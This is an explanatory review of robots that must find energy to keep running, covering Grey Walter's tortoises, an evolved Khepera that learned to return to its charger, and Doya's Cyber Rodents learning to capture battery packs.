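# Robots that must forage for energy to keep operating

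## What it means for a robot to depend on finding energy

An energy-dependent robot must keep obtaining energy from its surroundings to keep operating. Most robots don't have to find their own energy. A factory arm draws current through a cable, and a toy robot's owner changes its batteries. Since the late 1940s, a few researchers have built machines that had to reach a charger, pick up a battery pack or digest food to keep moving. The two best-known families are the Cyber Rodents, which captured battery packs in Kenji Doya's laboratory in Japan, and the EcoBots of Bristol, which ran on electricity from bacteria.

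A robot can steer itself around a building all day and still rely on people for its power. Ieropoulos, Melhuish and Greenman, in *Artificial Metabolism* (2003), describe a robot whose batteries a person charges before releasing it, and which returns to base when the charge runs low. It makes its own control decisions but could not replenish its energy without a human. Pfeifer and Scheier, in the textbook chapter *Embodied Cognitive Science*, likewise say that a robot running off a power cable is not self-sufficient. Energetic autonomy is the ability to get and manage one's own energy over long periods without human help. Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues, in *Artificial symbiosis* (2005), contrast it with computational autonomy, the ability to carry out computing tasks with little human intervention, which roboticists had studied far more.

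A robot can supply its own energy without deciding its own actions. *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots* (Wawerla, 2010) gives the example of the Mars Exploration Rovers, which ran on solar power but moved only when mission control in Pasadena told them to. Self-sufficiency also depends on the surroundings, and a solar robot in the constant daylight of an Arctic summer is trivially self-sufficient. Finding energy becomes a problem for the robot's program when it takes time and effort that the robot could have spent on something else.

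The Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda set out that problem in the early 1960s with an imaginary robot, the Fungus Eater. It mines uranium ore on a distant planet and lives on a fungus that grows there. Every activity, including thinking, uses up fungus, and the robot stops for good if its store runs out. It cannot gather ore and fungus at the same time. Wawerla points out that the story is flawed because Toda put no upper limit on the store, so the robot could collect all the fungus first and then mine without interruption. A real battery has a limited capacity, so a robot that runs on one must refuel repeatedly.

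### The basic cycle and the lethal limit

McFarland and Spier (1997), in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*, called this repeated round the basic cycle: the robot works, finds fuel, refuels and starts again. Their approach came from the study of animal behaviour. It plots the robot's condition as a point on a graph, with an axis for each quantity that matters to the robot. Suppose one axis is energy and the other is money earned for the owner. Work moves the point towards more money and less energy. Searching for a charger uses energy and earns nothing, while refuelling restores energy and sometimes costs money. The point need not return to where it began, since the robot may make a profit over the round. But if it ends each round with slightly less charge than the last, it will eventually fail.

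A robot that must find its own energy fails when it crosses a lethal limit, the level of a vital resource below which it cannot recover by its own action. *Artificial symbiosis in EcoBots* (Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, 2009) defines energetic autonomy partly as never running up an irrecoverable debt in any vital resource. Pfeifer and Scheier apply the same idea to the robot's work. In their example, a robot that collects soda cans stays at its charger for so long that the cans pile up faster than it can ever clear them, leaving it with a deficit it cannot make up even though its battery is full.

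The lethal limit for energy usually lies above zero, because a robot needs some charge to get back to a charger. In an invented example, a full battery lasts 60 minutes, the drain is the same whatever the robot does, and the work site is 10 minutes' drive from the only charger. A robot that leaves the charger with a full battery can work for 40 minutes, but must start back by minute 50. If it leaves at minute 51, it stops one minute short of the charger. A robot that stays past minute 50 continues to work normally, but can no longer reach the charger. The limit also depends on the robot's distance from the charger and how long the charger takes to find. A robot that drove straight away from the charger would have to turn round at minute 30, and if the charger took five minutes to locate, the robot at the work site would have to leave by minute 45.

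Wawerla and Vaughan (2008) state in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour* the general rule that the reserve a robot needs to reach its charger equals the travel time multiplied by the rate at which driving uses energy. Their simulated robot took about 85 seconds to reach its charger, drew 2 amperes while driving and had a battery of 2.8 ampere-hours, so the reserve was less than 2 per cent of a full charge. But the travel time varied by up to six seconds, so a robot with no margin would sometimes have run out on the way.

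Wawerla and Vaughan also found that a robot should sometimes not return to refuel. Suppose that work loses value with delay, so that each time step multiplies its worth by a factor β smaller than 1. If the first shift earns R and a full cycle of working, travelling and refuelling takes T steps, the second shift is worth R × β^T, the third R × β^(2T), and all shifts after the first together R × β^T / (1 − β^T). A robot that stays at the work site until its battery is empty gives up those later shifts, but does a little extra work with the charge it would have used to drive home. If that extra work is worth at least as much as all the later shifts, as it might be in a rescue mission, the best policy is to run the battery flat and stop for good. Wawerla and Vaughan measure success by the reward the work earns, regardless of how long the robot lasts, so a robot has a reason to refuel only if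 there is work worth doing afterwards.

McFarland and Spier used a simpler rule on real robots. For each need, the program multiplied the size of the deficit by the strength of the cue, meaning how clearly the sensors detected something that would meet the need. The robot then acted on the need with the larger product. Wawerla explains that the rule fails when no charger is in view, because the cue is then zero and so is the product, however empty the battery. Spier fixed this by adding a small permanent cue, which amounts to assuming that there is a charger somewhere. The rule still involves no looking ahead, so a robot following it could not work out that it must leave by minute 50.

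Luc Steels designed the robots' arena in Brussels, in collaboration with McFarland. Blue lights marked the charging stations, which shared a fixed supply of energy with boxes that had lamps on top. A robot could work for energy by bumping into a box, which reduced the box's consumption for a while and left more for the robot.

### Grey Walter's tortoises

The first robots with a way to recharge themselves are much older than this theory. William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, built two small three-wheeled machines at home with the help of Vivian Walter, and was showing them to the press by December 1949. He called them Elmer and Elsie, and they became known as the tortoises because of their shells. Walter wanted to find out whether very few parts, richly connected, could produce complex behaviour. Each tortoise had two vacuum tubes, which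 he compared to two nerve cells.

In *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003), Holland reconstructs the circuit from Walter's notes. A photoelectric cell turned with the front wheel, so it always faced the way the tortoise was heading. The two tubes amplified its signal one after the other, and each tube worked a relay that switched the motors. In the dark, the steering motor turned the front wheel continuously while the driving motor ran at half speed, and the tortoise wandered in loops. In moderate light, the signal was strong enough after both stages of amplification to switch the second relay. The steering stopped, the driving motor went to full speed, and the tortoise ran towards the light. Close to a bright lamp, the signal was strong enough after one stage to switch the first relay as well, which restarted the steering and made the tortoise veer away.

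The recharging scheme relied on a quirk of this circuit. As the battery ran down, the tubes amplified less, so a lamp that would have repelled a freshly charged tortoise no longer did, even though no part of the tortoise measured its charge. Walter put a 20-watt lamp and an automatic charger inside a hutch. A tortoise with a full battery approached the hutch and turned away, whereas one with a weak battery ran right up to the lamp and into the charger. The charger held it still until the battery was full, after which the lamp repelled it again and it left.

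Holland found no record that the whole cycle ever ran with complete success. There is good evidence for part of it. Time-exposure photographs, taken with a candle on Elsie's back, trace her path into the hutch from two starting points. They show that a tortoise could home in on the lamp, but not how much charge its battery held, and a typed description from the institute calls the behaviour simple goal-seeking. A 1950 BBC newsreel said that Elsie ran home to recharge when her batteries began to fail, but Holland concludes that someone had almost certainly disabled the steering for that shot to make her run straight. Walter admitted in his 1953 book *The Living Brain* that, left to themselves, "a majority of the creatures would perish by the wayside". The lamp later set fire to the hutch, and nobody fitted a charger to the replacement.

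Walter's design was sound in principle, and his tortoises did approach the lamp, but even after later tests, no one has demonstrated that they kept themselves charged. According to the University of the West of England's *The Grey Walter Online Archive*, Walter's technician W. J. "Bunny" Warren built six more tortoises in 1951, and one of them turned up in Bristol in early 1995. The web page *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015) reports that neither a restored tortoise nor modern replicas have homed in on a lamp because of a low battery, though it suggests that careful adjustment of the relays and the right room lighting would probably be enough. The same page reprints a 1951 article by K. H. Fletcher, who explains the homing differently. He says a weak battery cannot drive the steering motor, so the tortoise cannot turn away. Fletcher may have seen the effect and guessed at the cause, or he may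 only have been repeating what the machine was supposed to do. Other accounts omit the doubt, such as a Carnegie Mellon University caption that states as fact that the tortoises danced near the lit hutch until their batteries ran low and then went in.

### Three kinds of energy dependence

Researchers have used the word "energy" for quite different things in these experiments, and the difference affects what a result can show.

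- **A simulated battery** is a number in the program. It falls with time or with each action and ends the robot's trial at zero, while the real power comes from elsewhere, perhaps through a cable. The experimenter chooses how fast the number falls and can reset it at will, which makes thousands of trials practical.
- **A measured real battery** supplies the robot's power, and a sensor reports its charge to the program. The robot's behaviour can then respond to an actual shortage. The experimenters may still step in before the battery is empty, so a low reading need not lead to a shutdown.
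- **Power whose loss physically stops the machine** needs no rule in the program to give it effect. When the supply fails, the motors and electronics stop, whatever the program contains. EcoBot-II, for example, ran in an open arena until it came to a complete stop.

One robot can fall under more than one of these headings. The Chatterbox robot has a real battery with a charge gauge, but Wawerla and Vaughan simulated both the robot and its energy in their experiments. The tortoises had no gauge, but they depended on a real battery and would stop without it. An experiment with a simulated battery can show that a behaviour would keep a robot supplied under the experimenter's rules, but not that the robot would cope with an ageing battery or a poor contact at the charger.

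### Learning and artificial evolution

In many of the later experiments, the designers left some of the robot's behaviour to learning or artificial evolution instead of writing it all by hand. A controller is whatever turns a robot's sensor readings into actions. In the tortoises it was a pair of tubes and relays, and in later robots it is usually a program, often a neural network. A neural network is made of simple connected units that each add up their inputs and pass on a result. Every connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Changing the weights changes what the robot does in a given situation.

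Reinforcement learning adjusts a controller by trial and error. The robot acts, receives a numerical score set by a rule called the reward function, and learns to favour actions that have led to higher scores over time. A designer might give one point for reaching a charger and nothing otherwise. Reward is separate from energy. A robot powered by a cable can learn to visit a charger it does not need, and a robot can run out of energy while collecting points for something else.

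Artificial evolution works on a population of individuals, each with a genotype, a list of inherited numbers from which the computer builds its controller. Under selection, individuals that do better leave more offspring. Doing better may mean scoring high on a test that the experimenter wrote, or simply lasting long enough to reproduce. Crossover makes a new list by joining parts of two parents' lists, and mutation changes a few numbers at random. Over many generations, this process can produce controllers that nobody designed.

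The need for energy makes both methods awkward to use on a real robot. Wawerla argues that trial and error does not suit a single robot during its lifetime, because one bad trial can leave it without power. A robot also has to run on a nearly empty battery to learn how to behave with one. A simulated battery removes the danger, but it also makes the robot's need for energy less real.

### Two questions about these robots

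One question about these machines is what the need for energy added to their behaviour. A robot on a cable, with the right program or reward, might do everything done by a robot that must find a charger or stop. Finding a difference means looking at how the need affected when a robot worked, the risks it took or the habits that evolved in a population.

The second question is whether any of them had self-concern, meaning that its own continuation mattered to the robot itself. Self-preserving behaviour is a weaker notion that covers anything a system does that keeps it going, whatever the cause. A tortoise that entered its hutch on a weak battery would have been preserving itself in this sense, and the fall in amplification would fully explain its behaviour. Some philosophers propose that the missing ingredient is precariousness, the condition of a system that would fall apart if it stopped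 the activity that maintains it. A tortoise with a flat battery stayed intact and would run again once somebody charged it.

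## A robot that evolved the habit of returning to its charger

Grey Walter designed the circuit that was meant to bring his tortoises back to their hutch. In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (1996), Floreano and Mondada described a small robot that began returning to its charger although nobody had programmed it to. Working at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, they wanted to know whether artificial evolution could produce a fairly complex behaviour when the score used for selection did not measure it.

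They had begun with an easier task, evolving a robot to drive round a looping corridor. Its score rewarded speed, straight driving and distance from the walls. For the second experiment they removed the reward for straight driving and added a light, a charging area and a battery that ran down.

### The robot and its arena

The robot was a Khepera, a two-wheeled machine 55 millimetres across and weighing 70 grams. It had eight infrared sensors, six on one side and two on the other, which detected walls a few centimetres away. Two of them also measured the light in the room. Floreano and Mondada added a sensor underneath to tell black floor from grey, and another input gave the battery level.

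The arena measured 40 by 45 centimetres and was in a dark room. A tower with 15 small lamps stood in one corner, and the floor around it was black to a radius of about 8 centimetres. The black patch represented a charger, and driving over it refilled the battery instantly.

The experiment used a simulated battery, while the robot's real power came through a cable. A full charge lasted 50 steps of the control program, or about 20 seconds. Trials ended after 150 steps even if the robot still had charge, because a robot that stayed on the patch would otherwise have run forever. All the individuals took turns in the same physical robot. After each trial, the computer spun the wheels at random for five seconds and loaded the next individual.

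Floreano and Mondada's real batteries ran for about 40 minutes and took another 30 to recharge. They estimated that using them would have stretched the experiment from 10 days to about 6 years. This is plausible, since a population of 100 over 240 generations makes 24,000 trials, which at 70 minutes each would take more than three years even if no robot extended its trial by recharging.

The controller was a small neural network. Its 12 inputs fed five hidden units, which drove two output units, one for each wheel. The hidden units also received their own previous activity as feedback. This gave the network a short memory, so the same sensor readings could lead to different actions depending on what the robot had just been doing. Each genotype held 102 numbers: 60 weights from inputs to hidden units, 25 for the feedback, 10 from hidden units to outputs, and 7 thresholds. These numbers stayed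 fixed throughout a trial, so no individual learned during its life. Selection by score, followed by crossover and mutation, then produced the next generation.

### A score with no term for the charger

At each step the robot earned

V(1 − i)

where V is the average speed at which the wheels turn and i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A robot with fast wheels and no wall nearby earns close to 1, and one that has stopped or is touching a wall earns close to 0. The robot does not even have to go anywhere. Spinning on the spot in the middle of the arena would score well, as Floreano and Mondada pointed out.

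The program added up these points and divided the total by 150, the greatest possible number of steps, however long the robot had lasted. This made charging worthwhile, because a robot that never recharges has only 50 steps in which to score, so even a perfect performance gives it 50/150, or 0.33. One recharge at the last moment raises the maximum to 100/150, or 0.67, and a second raises it to 1. Floreano and Mondada calculated that the highest score possible in practice was about 0.7. A robot that scored at the same rate but never recharged would finish with about 0.23.

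A robot scored nothing for time spent on the black patch. The formula would have given almost nothing there anyway, since the patch was small and close to two walls. A robot that parked on it would last all 150 steps and score about zero. The best policy was therefore to visit the charger as rarely as possible and leave at once. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, note that a robot needed at least two visits to last the full trial. A robot that always returned with five steps of charge left would need three, because after two visits it would run out at step 140.

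The charger was thus missing from the formula but present in the rules of the trial. Charge bought time, and time was worth points.

### What the best robot did

Floreano and Mondada left the robot running for 10 days and went into the room only to replace blown lamps. Scores were still rising when they ended the experiment after 240 generations. Over the last 90 generations, the best individuals lived longer and spent less time on the patch.

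They then studied the best individual of the final generation. It left the patch quickly, crossed the arena in long, nearly straight runs and turned right whenever it met a wall. After three or four such turns it usually headed back. It reached the patch with about 10 per cent of its charge left, enough for some five steps or a little under two seconds, and stayed only long enough to turn round. Later accounts from the same laboratory give smaller margins. Floreano, in *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments*, puts the remaining charge at about 2 per cent, or one step. Floreano and Mondada, in *Evolutionary Neurocontrollers for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, give two or three steps. On any of these figures, a two-second delay on the way back would have ended the trial.

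A robot that bounced around a small arena would cross the charging corner now and then, so regular returns don't prove that the robot was responding to its battery. In the first of two tests of this, Floreano and Mondada switched off the lamps. The robot drove much as before, though in more curved paths, until it had 18 steps left, about a third of a full charge. It then began to circle in the middle of the arena. They inferred that the robot normally began to steer by the light at around this charge level, and that it was probably circling to try to find the light.

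The second test is stronger. The robot started from four points, all equally far from the charging area, with a full battery reading and again with a reading of 0.12, enough for six steps at most. It avoided the black patch when the reading was full and drove straight there when it was low. The starting points were the same, so the difference in behavior came from the battery reading.

### The unit that rose as the charge fell

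Floreano and Mondada also recorded the five hidden units while the robot was driving. One of them, labelled v_h4, stayed low for most of a run, except in the two steps after each turn. When the battery ran low, its activity rose steadily until the robot reached the patch. They concluded that this unit monitored the battery and helped to plan the last part of the route. They found the same pattern in all their free runs, including the one in the dark, which suggests that the rise was not just a response to the lamps looking brighter as the robot approached them.

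To see whether the unit also responded to the robot's location, the researchers set the robot down at regularly spaced points and took one reading at each. They did this with the battery full and low, and with the robot facing toward and away from the light, while holding the feedback signals at their average level. The activity of v_h4 varied smoothly across the arena, in a pattern that changed with the direction the robot faced. When the robot faced away from the light, the pattern lined up with the charging corner.

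Floreano and Mondada compared this to cells in and near the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation. Some of these cells fire only when the rat is in a certain place, and others only when its head points a certain way. They said the likeness was only functional, because the robot's unit marked places by its level of activity instead of by firing at one spot. They also claimed that the robot had developed an internal representation of its surroundings, so stimulus and reaction alone could not explain its behaviour.

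The map readings are weak support for that conclusion because, with the feedback held constant, the activity of v_h4 depended only on what the sensors were reading at that moment. Brightness and distance from the walls change smoothly from place to place, so the activity of a unit that responds to them will also change smoothly and look like a map when plotted. The better evidence for something beyond stimulus and reaction is that the robot could not even navigate properly when Floreano and Mondada cut all the feedback.

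When the robot drove freely, v_h4 became more active as the charge fell, but in the map readings it was about equally active at full and low charge. Floreano and Mondada suggested in 1996 that the unit did two jobs and that each way of measuring it showed only one of them. In their later review, they wrote that the network took account of the battery elsewhere. Both explanations could be right if the battery affected v_h4 mainly through feedback from other units, which the map readings held constant. Disabling v_h4 alone would have shown whether the robot needed it to return to the charger, but they describe no such test.

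### Where the habit failed

The best robot missed the patch on its first attempt from some starting positions and angles, mostly by a few millimetres and at worst by 3 centimetres. It could reach the patch from those places if it was already moving, because its recent movements then affected the feedback. Once it had found the patch, it always returned many times.

Changing the arena caused worse failures. When Floreano moved the lamps to another corner but left the black patch where it was, the robot drove to the lamps and circled near them until its charge ran out. The lamps had been over the charger in every trial as its ancestors evolved, so there had been no selection for finding it any other way. In another test, he stopped the patch from refilling the battery and changed nothing else. The robot had no way to give up on a charger that didn't work, and it kept moving over the patch until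 its charge ran out.

Further evolution corrected the error. With the lamps in a new corner, about 20 more generations produced an individual as good as the original best one, in less than a tenth of the time the first run had taken. Only the population adapted, because each individual's weights stayed fixed throughout its life.

Obstacles were a more serious problem. When Floreano and Mondada put small round objects in the arena from the beginning, the robots never learned to reach the charger regularly. Adding the objects only after the robots had evolved to find the charger worked a little better, but after almost 1,000 hours the best individuals could reach it from only a few starting positions. Floreano and Mondada admitted that this raised serious doubts about whether the approach would work in harsher environments, and proposed letting the robots learn during their lives.

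A later simulation suggests that this habit can evolve even when there are obstacles in the arena. In *Evolving Symbolic Controllers*, Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag (2003) also made the original task harder by moving the charger between trials, making a full recharge take 100 steps, and giving the robot no sensor for the black floor. Controllers that had evolved in an empty arena could not get past an obstacle to the charger, but controllers that evolved with obstacles did almost as well as those that evolved without them. The simulated runs included roughly fifteen times as many trials as the 10-day experiment, which may partly explain their success.

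Godzik and colleagues also found that a robot could score well without managing its energy carefully. Most of the controllers that set the robot's movements directly seemed to just stay near the charger and enter it at random. Those that set the wheel speeds still averaged 94 per cent of the best design's score. In the best design, a network switched between behaviours that had evolved separately, and the robot explored until its charge was dangerously low, went to the light and waited there until the battery was full.

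### Whether the robot set its own sub-goals

Floreano and Mondada described driving straight, finding the charger and returning in time as "sub-goals created by the agent itself" to maximise a more general score. In their later review they put "goal" in quotation marks, but still called the goal self-selected. They contrasted their method with reinforcement learning, in which the experimenter usually decides what counts as good for the robot. They suggested that artificial evolution might let robots develop their own values.

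The experimenters were right that their formula did not specify the return to the charger. But the robot did not choose it either. The score was not one of the network's inputs, and the weights never changed during a trial, so the robot could not compare the results of recharging with those of spinning in the middle of the floor. The computer compared the controllers' scores and copied the controllers that scored higher. The experimenters had also decided that an empty battery would end the trial, put lamps over the charger and given the robot a battery sensor.

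An unplanned result is also not necessarily a goal. In the corridor experiment, the formula did not specify which end of the round robot should lead, but the best robots all ended up driving with the six-sensor side in front, because those that drove the other way got stuck in corners they could not detect. Selection produced this behavior in the same way, but nobody would call driving with that side in front the robot's goal.

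Seth, in *Noise and the Pursuit of Complexity*, showed that the same formula could also produce much simpler robots. He repeated the experiment in simulation, sometimes with a lot of random variation in the sensors, movements and arena, and sometimes with very little. Both versions produced robots that kept returning to the charger, and they took similar paths in the normal arena. Seth then removed the light in one test and the black patch in another. The robots from the predictable simulation behaved as before, because they had evolved only to drive straight and turn at walls, which happened to take them over the charger often enough in that arena. The robots from the noisy simulation circled when the light was missing and searched around the corner when the patch was missing. Seth examined six robots of each kind, and all of them followed this pattern.

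So a robot can meet its need for energy without its battery level having much effect on what it does. In *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis*, Seth uses Herbert Simon's example of an ant crossing a beach. The ant's path is complicated because the sand is uneven, but its rule may be as simple as turning away from each clump. The Lausanne robot was less simple than Seth's wall-turners, since the test from four starting points showed that its battery reading changed where it went. As its charge fell, it switched from roaming to approaching the light. If "sub-goal" means no more than that, the robot had one. But the switch only sent the robot toward the light, so when Floreano moved the lamps, the robot went away from the charger it needed.

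Floreano and Mondada wanted to reduce the experimenter's influence further. They suggested repeating the experiment without a fitness function and copying the individuals that lived longest, an idea close to the selection later used with the Cyber Rodents. In the Lausanne arena, though, this would have removed the reason to leave the charger. Robots earned points for turning their wheels while away from walls. Without those points, a robot that stayed on the black patch would have done as well as one that explored and came back in time, because its battery would always have been full and it would have lived for the maximum of 150 steps.

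## A robot colony that learned to capture battery packs

Unlike the Lausanne robots, the Cyber Rodents learned to find energy by trial and error during their lives, and evolution mainly changed how they learned. Kenji Doya's group built them in the early 2000s. The project began at the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute near Kyoto and continued at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST).

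The group wanted to understand where reward and emotion come from. Doya argued that hunger, thirst and pain help an individual to survive, while sexual drive and love help it to reproduce and protect its kin. The group therefore required its robots, like living things, to preserve themselves by recharging and to reproduce by passing on genes. Elfwing (2003), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Automatic Construction of the Structure*, explained that researchers chose the rewards arbitrarily in ordinary reinforcement learning, for example by giving a chess program a point for winning. In a model of a living thing, rewards should instead serve self-preservation and self-reproduction.

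Doya did not expect the robots to do housework or care for patients any time soon, though he thought hobbyists might enjoy watching them evolve, like "some kind of high-tech bonsai art". The project also had a practical side. According to its web page, OIST's *Adaptive Systems Group* tried to make the robots adapt several things that human experts usually tune by hand, including the learning settings, the reward function and the learning algorithm.

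### The robot

A Cyber Rodent is 22 centimetres long and weighs 1.75 kilograms, about 25 times as much as the Khepera used in Lausanne. It has two wheels and a top speed of 1.3 metres per second. Its sensors include a wide-angle camera, an infrared range sensor, seven infrared proximity sensors, gyros and accelerometers. The battery packs have coloured lights on top, and a chip in the robot picks out patches of colour in the camera image, so the robot can recognise a pack from a distance. It drives up, latches onto the pack with a magnetic jaw and recharges from it.

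The robots could not build new bodies, so they reproduced only in software. Two robots lined up and copied genotypes to each other through their infrared ports.

The robots could do all their learning on board, but they also had a wireless link to a host computer. The group combined hardware experiments with simulation. It had four Cyber Rodents, according to *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability* (Elfwing, 2007), a doctoral thesis from the project. That is too few for most kinds of artificial evolution, and Elfwing ran most of the thesis experiments in a simulator.

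### From random driving to a straight approach

In an experiment Doya describes, the researchers placed battery packs at random in a field and rewarded a robot when it caught one and recharged. The robot began by sending random commands to its wheels. As it learned which sensor readings and movements tended to come before a reward, it gradually began to drive straight to the nearest pack.

The project used several versions of reinforcement learning. In one of them, called Sarsa, the robot stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s. The situation might be "pack close by on the left" and the action "turn left". After each action, the program corrects the estimate:

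Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the robot has just received, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than immediate ones. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a better one based on what has just happened, and α sets how much of that difference the program adds.

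Suppose that a capture earns 1 point, α is 0.1, γ is 0.9 and all the estimates start at zero. The robot moves about aimlessly until it happens to drive forward into a pack directly in front of it. The estimate for driving forward in that situation rises to 0.1, and no other estimate changes. Some time later, the robot happens to turn until a nearby pack is directly in front of it, then drives forward again. The turn earns no reward, but it leads to a situation that the robot now values at 0.1, so the estimate for turning rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.009. Over many captures, value spreads back in this way from a capture to the moves that lead up to it, and the robot begins to turn towards packs further away.

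The number γ is also why the approach becomes straight. Each extra step before the capture multiplies the pack's value by 0.9, so a five-step detour reduces it by about 40 per cent.

### Evolving the learning settings

How well this works depends on a few numbers that the learning rule does not change, which Doya calls metaparameters. Two of the most important are the speed of memory updates and the amount of random exploration.

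The speed of memory update is α in the formula. If α is 0.5 instead of 0.1, the first capture raises the estimate for driving forward to 0.5, and the later turn gains 0.225 instead of 0.009. The robot therefore learns much more from its first few captures, but it also overreacts to accidents. If a pack slips out of the jaw and the robot gets nothing, the estimate falls by half instead of by a tenth.

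A number called the temperature, τ, controls how much the robot explores. The robot chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ). If Q is 0.6 for driving forward and 0.4 for turning away, the robot drives forward 55 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 per cent at 0.1. A high temperature helps a robot that has not yet found a good way to reach packs, but once it has, it captures fewer packs at a high temperature.

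Eriksson, Capi and Doya (2003), in *Evolution of meta-parameters in reinforcement learning algorithm*, used artificial evolution to find these numbers. They simulated robots foraging for packs, and according to Elfwing the number of packs changed while the robots were learning. As Doya describes the procedure, each robot's genotype held its learning settings. The robot had one period to learn, and the program then counted the packs it captured in a second period. Crossover and mutation of the best robots' genotypes produced the settings for the next generation. The offspring did not inherit what their parents had learned, so each started from random driving.

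Evolution produced settings that suited the environment, and the best value of one setting depended strongly on the others. This makes hand-tuning difficult, because an experimenter who changes the temperature may have to find the best α again. Eriksson and colleagues then tried the evolved settings on physical Cyber Rodents, and the settings helped the real robots learn too. Since the real robots learned with their own sensors and wheels, small errors in the simulator probably mattered less than they would have for a finished controller copied from simulation.

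Selection in this experiment rewarded foraging directly because the score was the number of packs captured, whereas Floreano and Mondada's score left out the charger. The experimenters had already decided that robots should look for packs, and used evolution only to find how the robots could best learn to do it.

In later simulations, Elfwing evolved the learning settings together with shaping rewards, extra rewards that speed up learning. The temperature soon fell to zero, so the robots always took the action with the highest estimate. With good shaping rewards, they apparently needed little random exploration.

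### Rewards for the sight of a pack

A robot rewarded only for capturing a battery pack may drive around for a long time before it learns anything. Designers often add smaller rewards along the way, but these are hard to choose. A robot rewarded for seeing a pack, for example, might learn to sit still and look at one. In *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning*, Uchibe and Doya (2008) let a group of real robots evolve the extra rewards.

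The experimenters divided the rewards into two types, extrinsic and intrinsic. They fixed the extrinsic rewards, which were for avoiding collisions, recharging from packs and mating. The intrinsic rewards depended on what the robot saw, such as a pack or another robot, and evolution set their values.

The learning rule did not simply add these rewards together. It tried to make the average intrinsic reward as large as possible while keeping the average of each extrinsic reward above a threshold:

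maximise ρ₁, subject to ρᵢ ≥ Gᵢ for every extrinsic reward i

Here ρ₁ is the average intrinsic reward, ρᵢ is the average of extrinsic reward i and Gᵢ is its threshold. In the method Uchibe and Doya describe in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards*, the program estimates after each episode how a small change to the controller would affect each average. If every extrinsic average is above its threshold, the program changes the controller in the direction that most increases the average intrinsic reward. If an extrinsic average is at or below its threshold, the program removes the part of the change that would affect that average and adds a correction to raise it.

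The researchers tested the method in simulation on a small problem with three situations and three actions. One action earned 2 points of intrinsic reward and 1, −1 and 0 points of the three extrinsic rewards, for a total of 2. A program that maximised the total therefore learned to choose that action, even though it pushed one extrinsic reward below its threshold of zero. The constrained method found the best policy that met all three thresholds.

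The threshold also affected what a robot learned. In another simulation, a robotic arm earned intrinsic reward for approaching any of four objects, and an extrinsic reward that was positive for one object, negative for another and zero for the other two. With the threshold at zero, the arm learned to avoid the harmful object. When Uchibe and Doya raised the threshold to 0.5, it gradually learned to touch only the object with the positive reward. For a foraging robot, the threshold works as a quota, because the robot must capture packs often enough to keep its average extrinsic reward from falling below it.

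The 2008 experiment used three Cyber Rodents in a walled field of 6 by 5 metres, with four obstacles and many battery packs. It relied on embodied evolution, in which robots reproduce by meeting and exchanging genotypes, with no central program ranking them. In a preliminary version of the work, Uchibe and Doya (2007) allowed a robot to mate only if it satisfied some of its constraints. After a successful mating, a genetic operation that depended on the robots' fitness altered the intrinsic rewards.

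All three robots were foraging after about 130 minutes. They took longer to learn to avoid obstacles than robots in the group's earlier studies, and Uchibe and Doya blamed the slow learning algorithm. Evolution produced useful extra rewards that encouraged the robots to approach packs and each other, without a designer choosing the rewards' values.

Without the constraints, however, a Cyber Rodent just wandered about, so the evolved rewards alone were not enough to make a robot forage. They helped it meet a demand for packs that came from the extrinsic rewards, which the experimenters had fixed in advance.

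### Several learners in one robot

In *Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Heterogeneous Modules*, Uchibe and Doya, from the same group, gave one real Cyber Rodent three programs for reaching a destination in a field with obstacles. One followed a fixed rule and drove straight at the destination, even if something was in the way. Another learned to react to what the robot could see at that moment, and took half a second per decision. The slowest used four landmarks to work out where the robot was, and took 1.2 seconds.

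Only one program drove the robot at a time, but all of them learned from the result. Each gave more weight to experience that it would likely have produced itself. When each learned alone, the program that reacted to the current view never did better than the fixed rule, and the one that used landmarks eventually did better but learned slowly. Together they matched the fixed rule after about 150 episodes and finished with the best performance, because the simple programs gave the complex one useful experience before it could drive well itself. The robot was rewarded for reaching the destination, so the experiment tested learning in general, not whether the robot could keep itself supplied with energy.

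### Whether the robots lived on the packs

It is unclear from the papers whether the physical Cyber Rodents depended on the battery packs they captured during the experiments, though they could recharge from them. Elfwing describes the Cyber Rodents as, to the group's knowledge, the first autonomous robots to survive by recharging and evolve by local communication. He also reports that Doya and Uchibe kept a colony of four going for hours, in work published in 2005. That run is the best evidence that real robots relied on captured packs for energy, but its strength depends on how long a Cyber Rodent can run on one full charge.

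But in the same thesis, Elfwing says that keeping the robots' internal batteries charged for long periods was one of the two biggest problems left to solve before the full system of learning and evolution could run on real robots. The simplest solution would be to program the recharging in advance. Elfwing cites the 2005 work for this, so the colony that ran for hours probably recharged by a fixed routine. Elfwing thought this was not ideal, because the robots were supposed to learn or evolve to maintain their own energy. The group was designing a new robot that would make the battery easier to monitor and recharging easier to control.

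Uchibe and Doya wrote that the foraging in their 2008 experiment was "sufficient for the CRs to continue to survive". This suggests that the packs supplied enough energy, but it does not establish that the researchers would have let a robot run down without them. About 130 minutes passed before all three robots could forage, so poor foraging did not quickly end the experiment. In the learning method, failing to capture enough packs meant that an average had dropped below a threshold. The program then changed the controller, whereas an empty battery would have stopped the robot.

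In other experiments, the packs were clearly only targets. In Elfwing's 2003 study, simulated robots captured packs and carried them back to a nest. Elfwing's later work gave each individual an energy level, but several "virtual agents" took turns controlling the same robot. If each agent kept its own level between turns, that level must have been a simulated battery, because a robot has only one internal supply.

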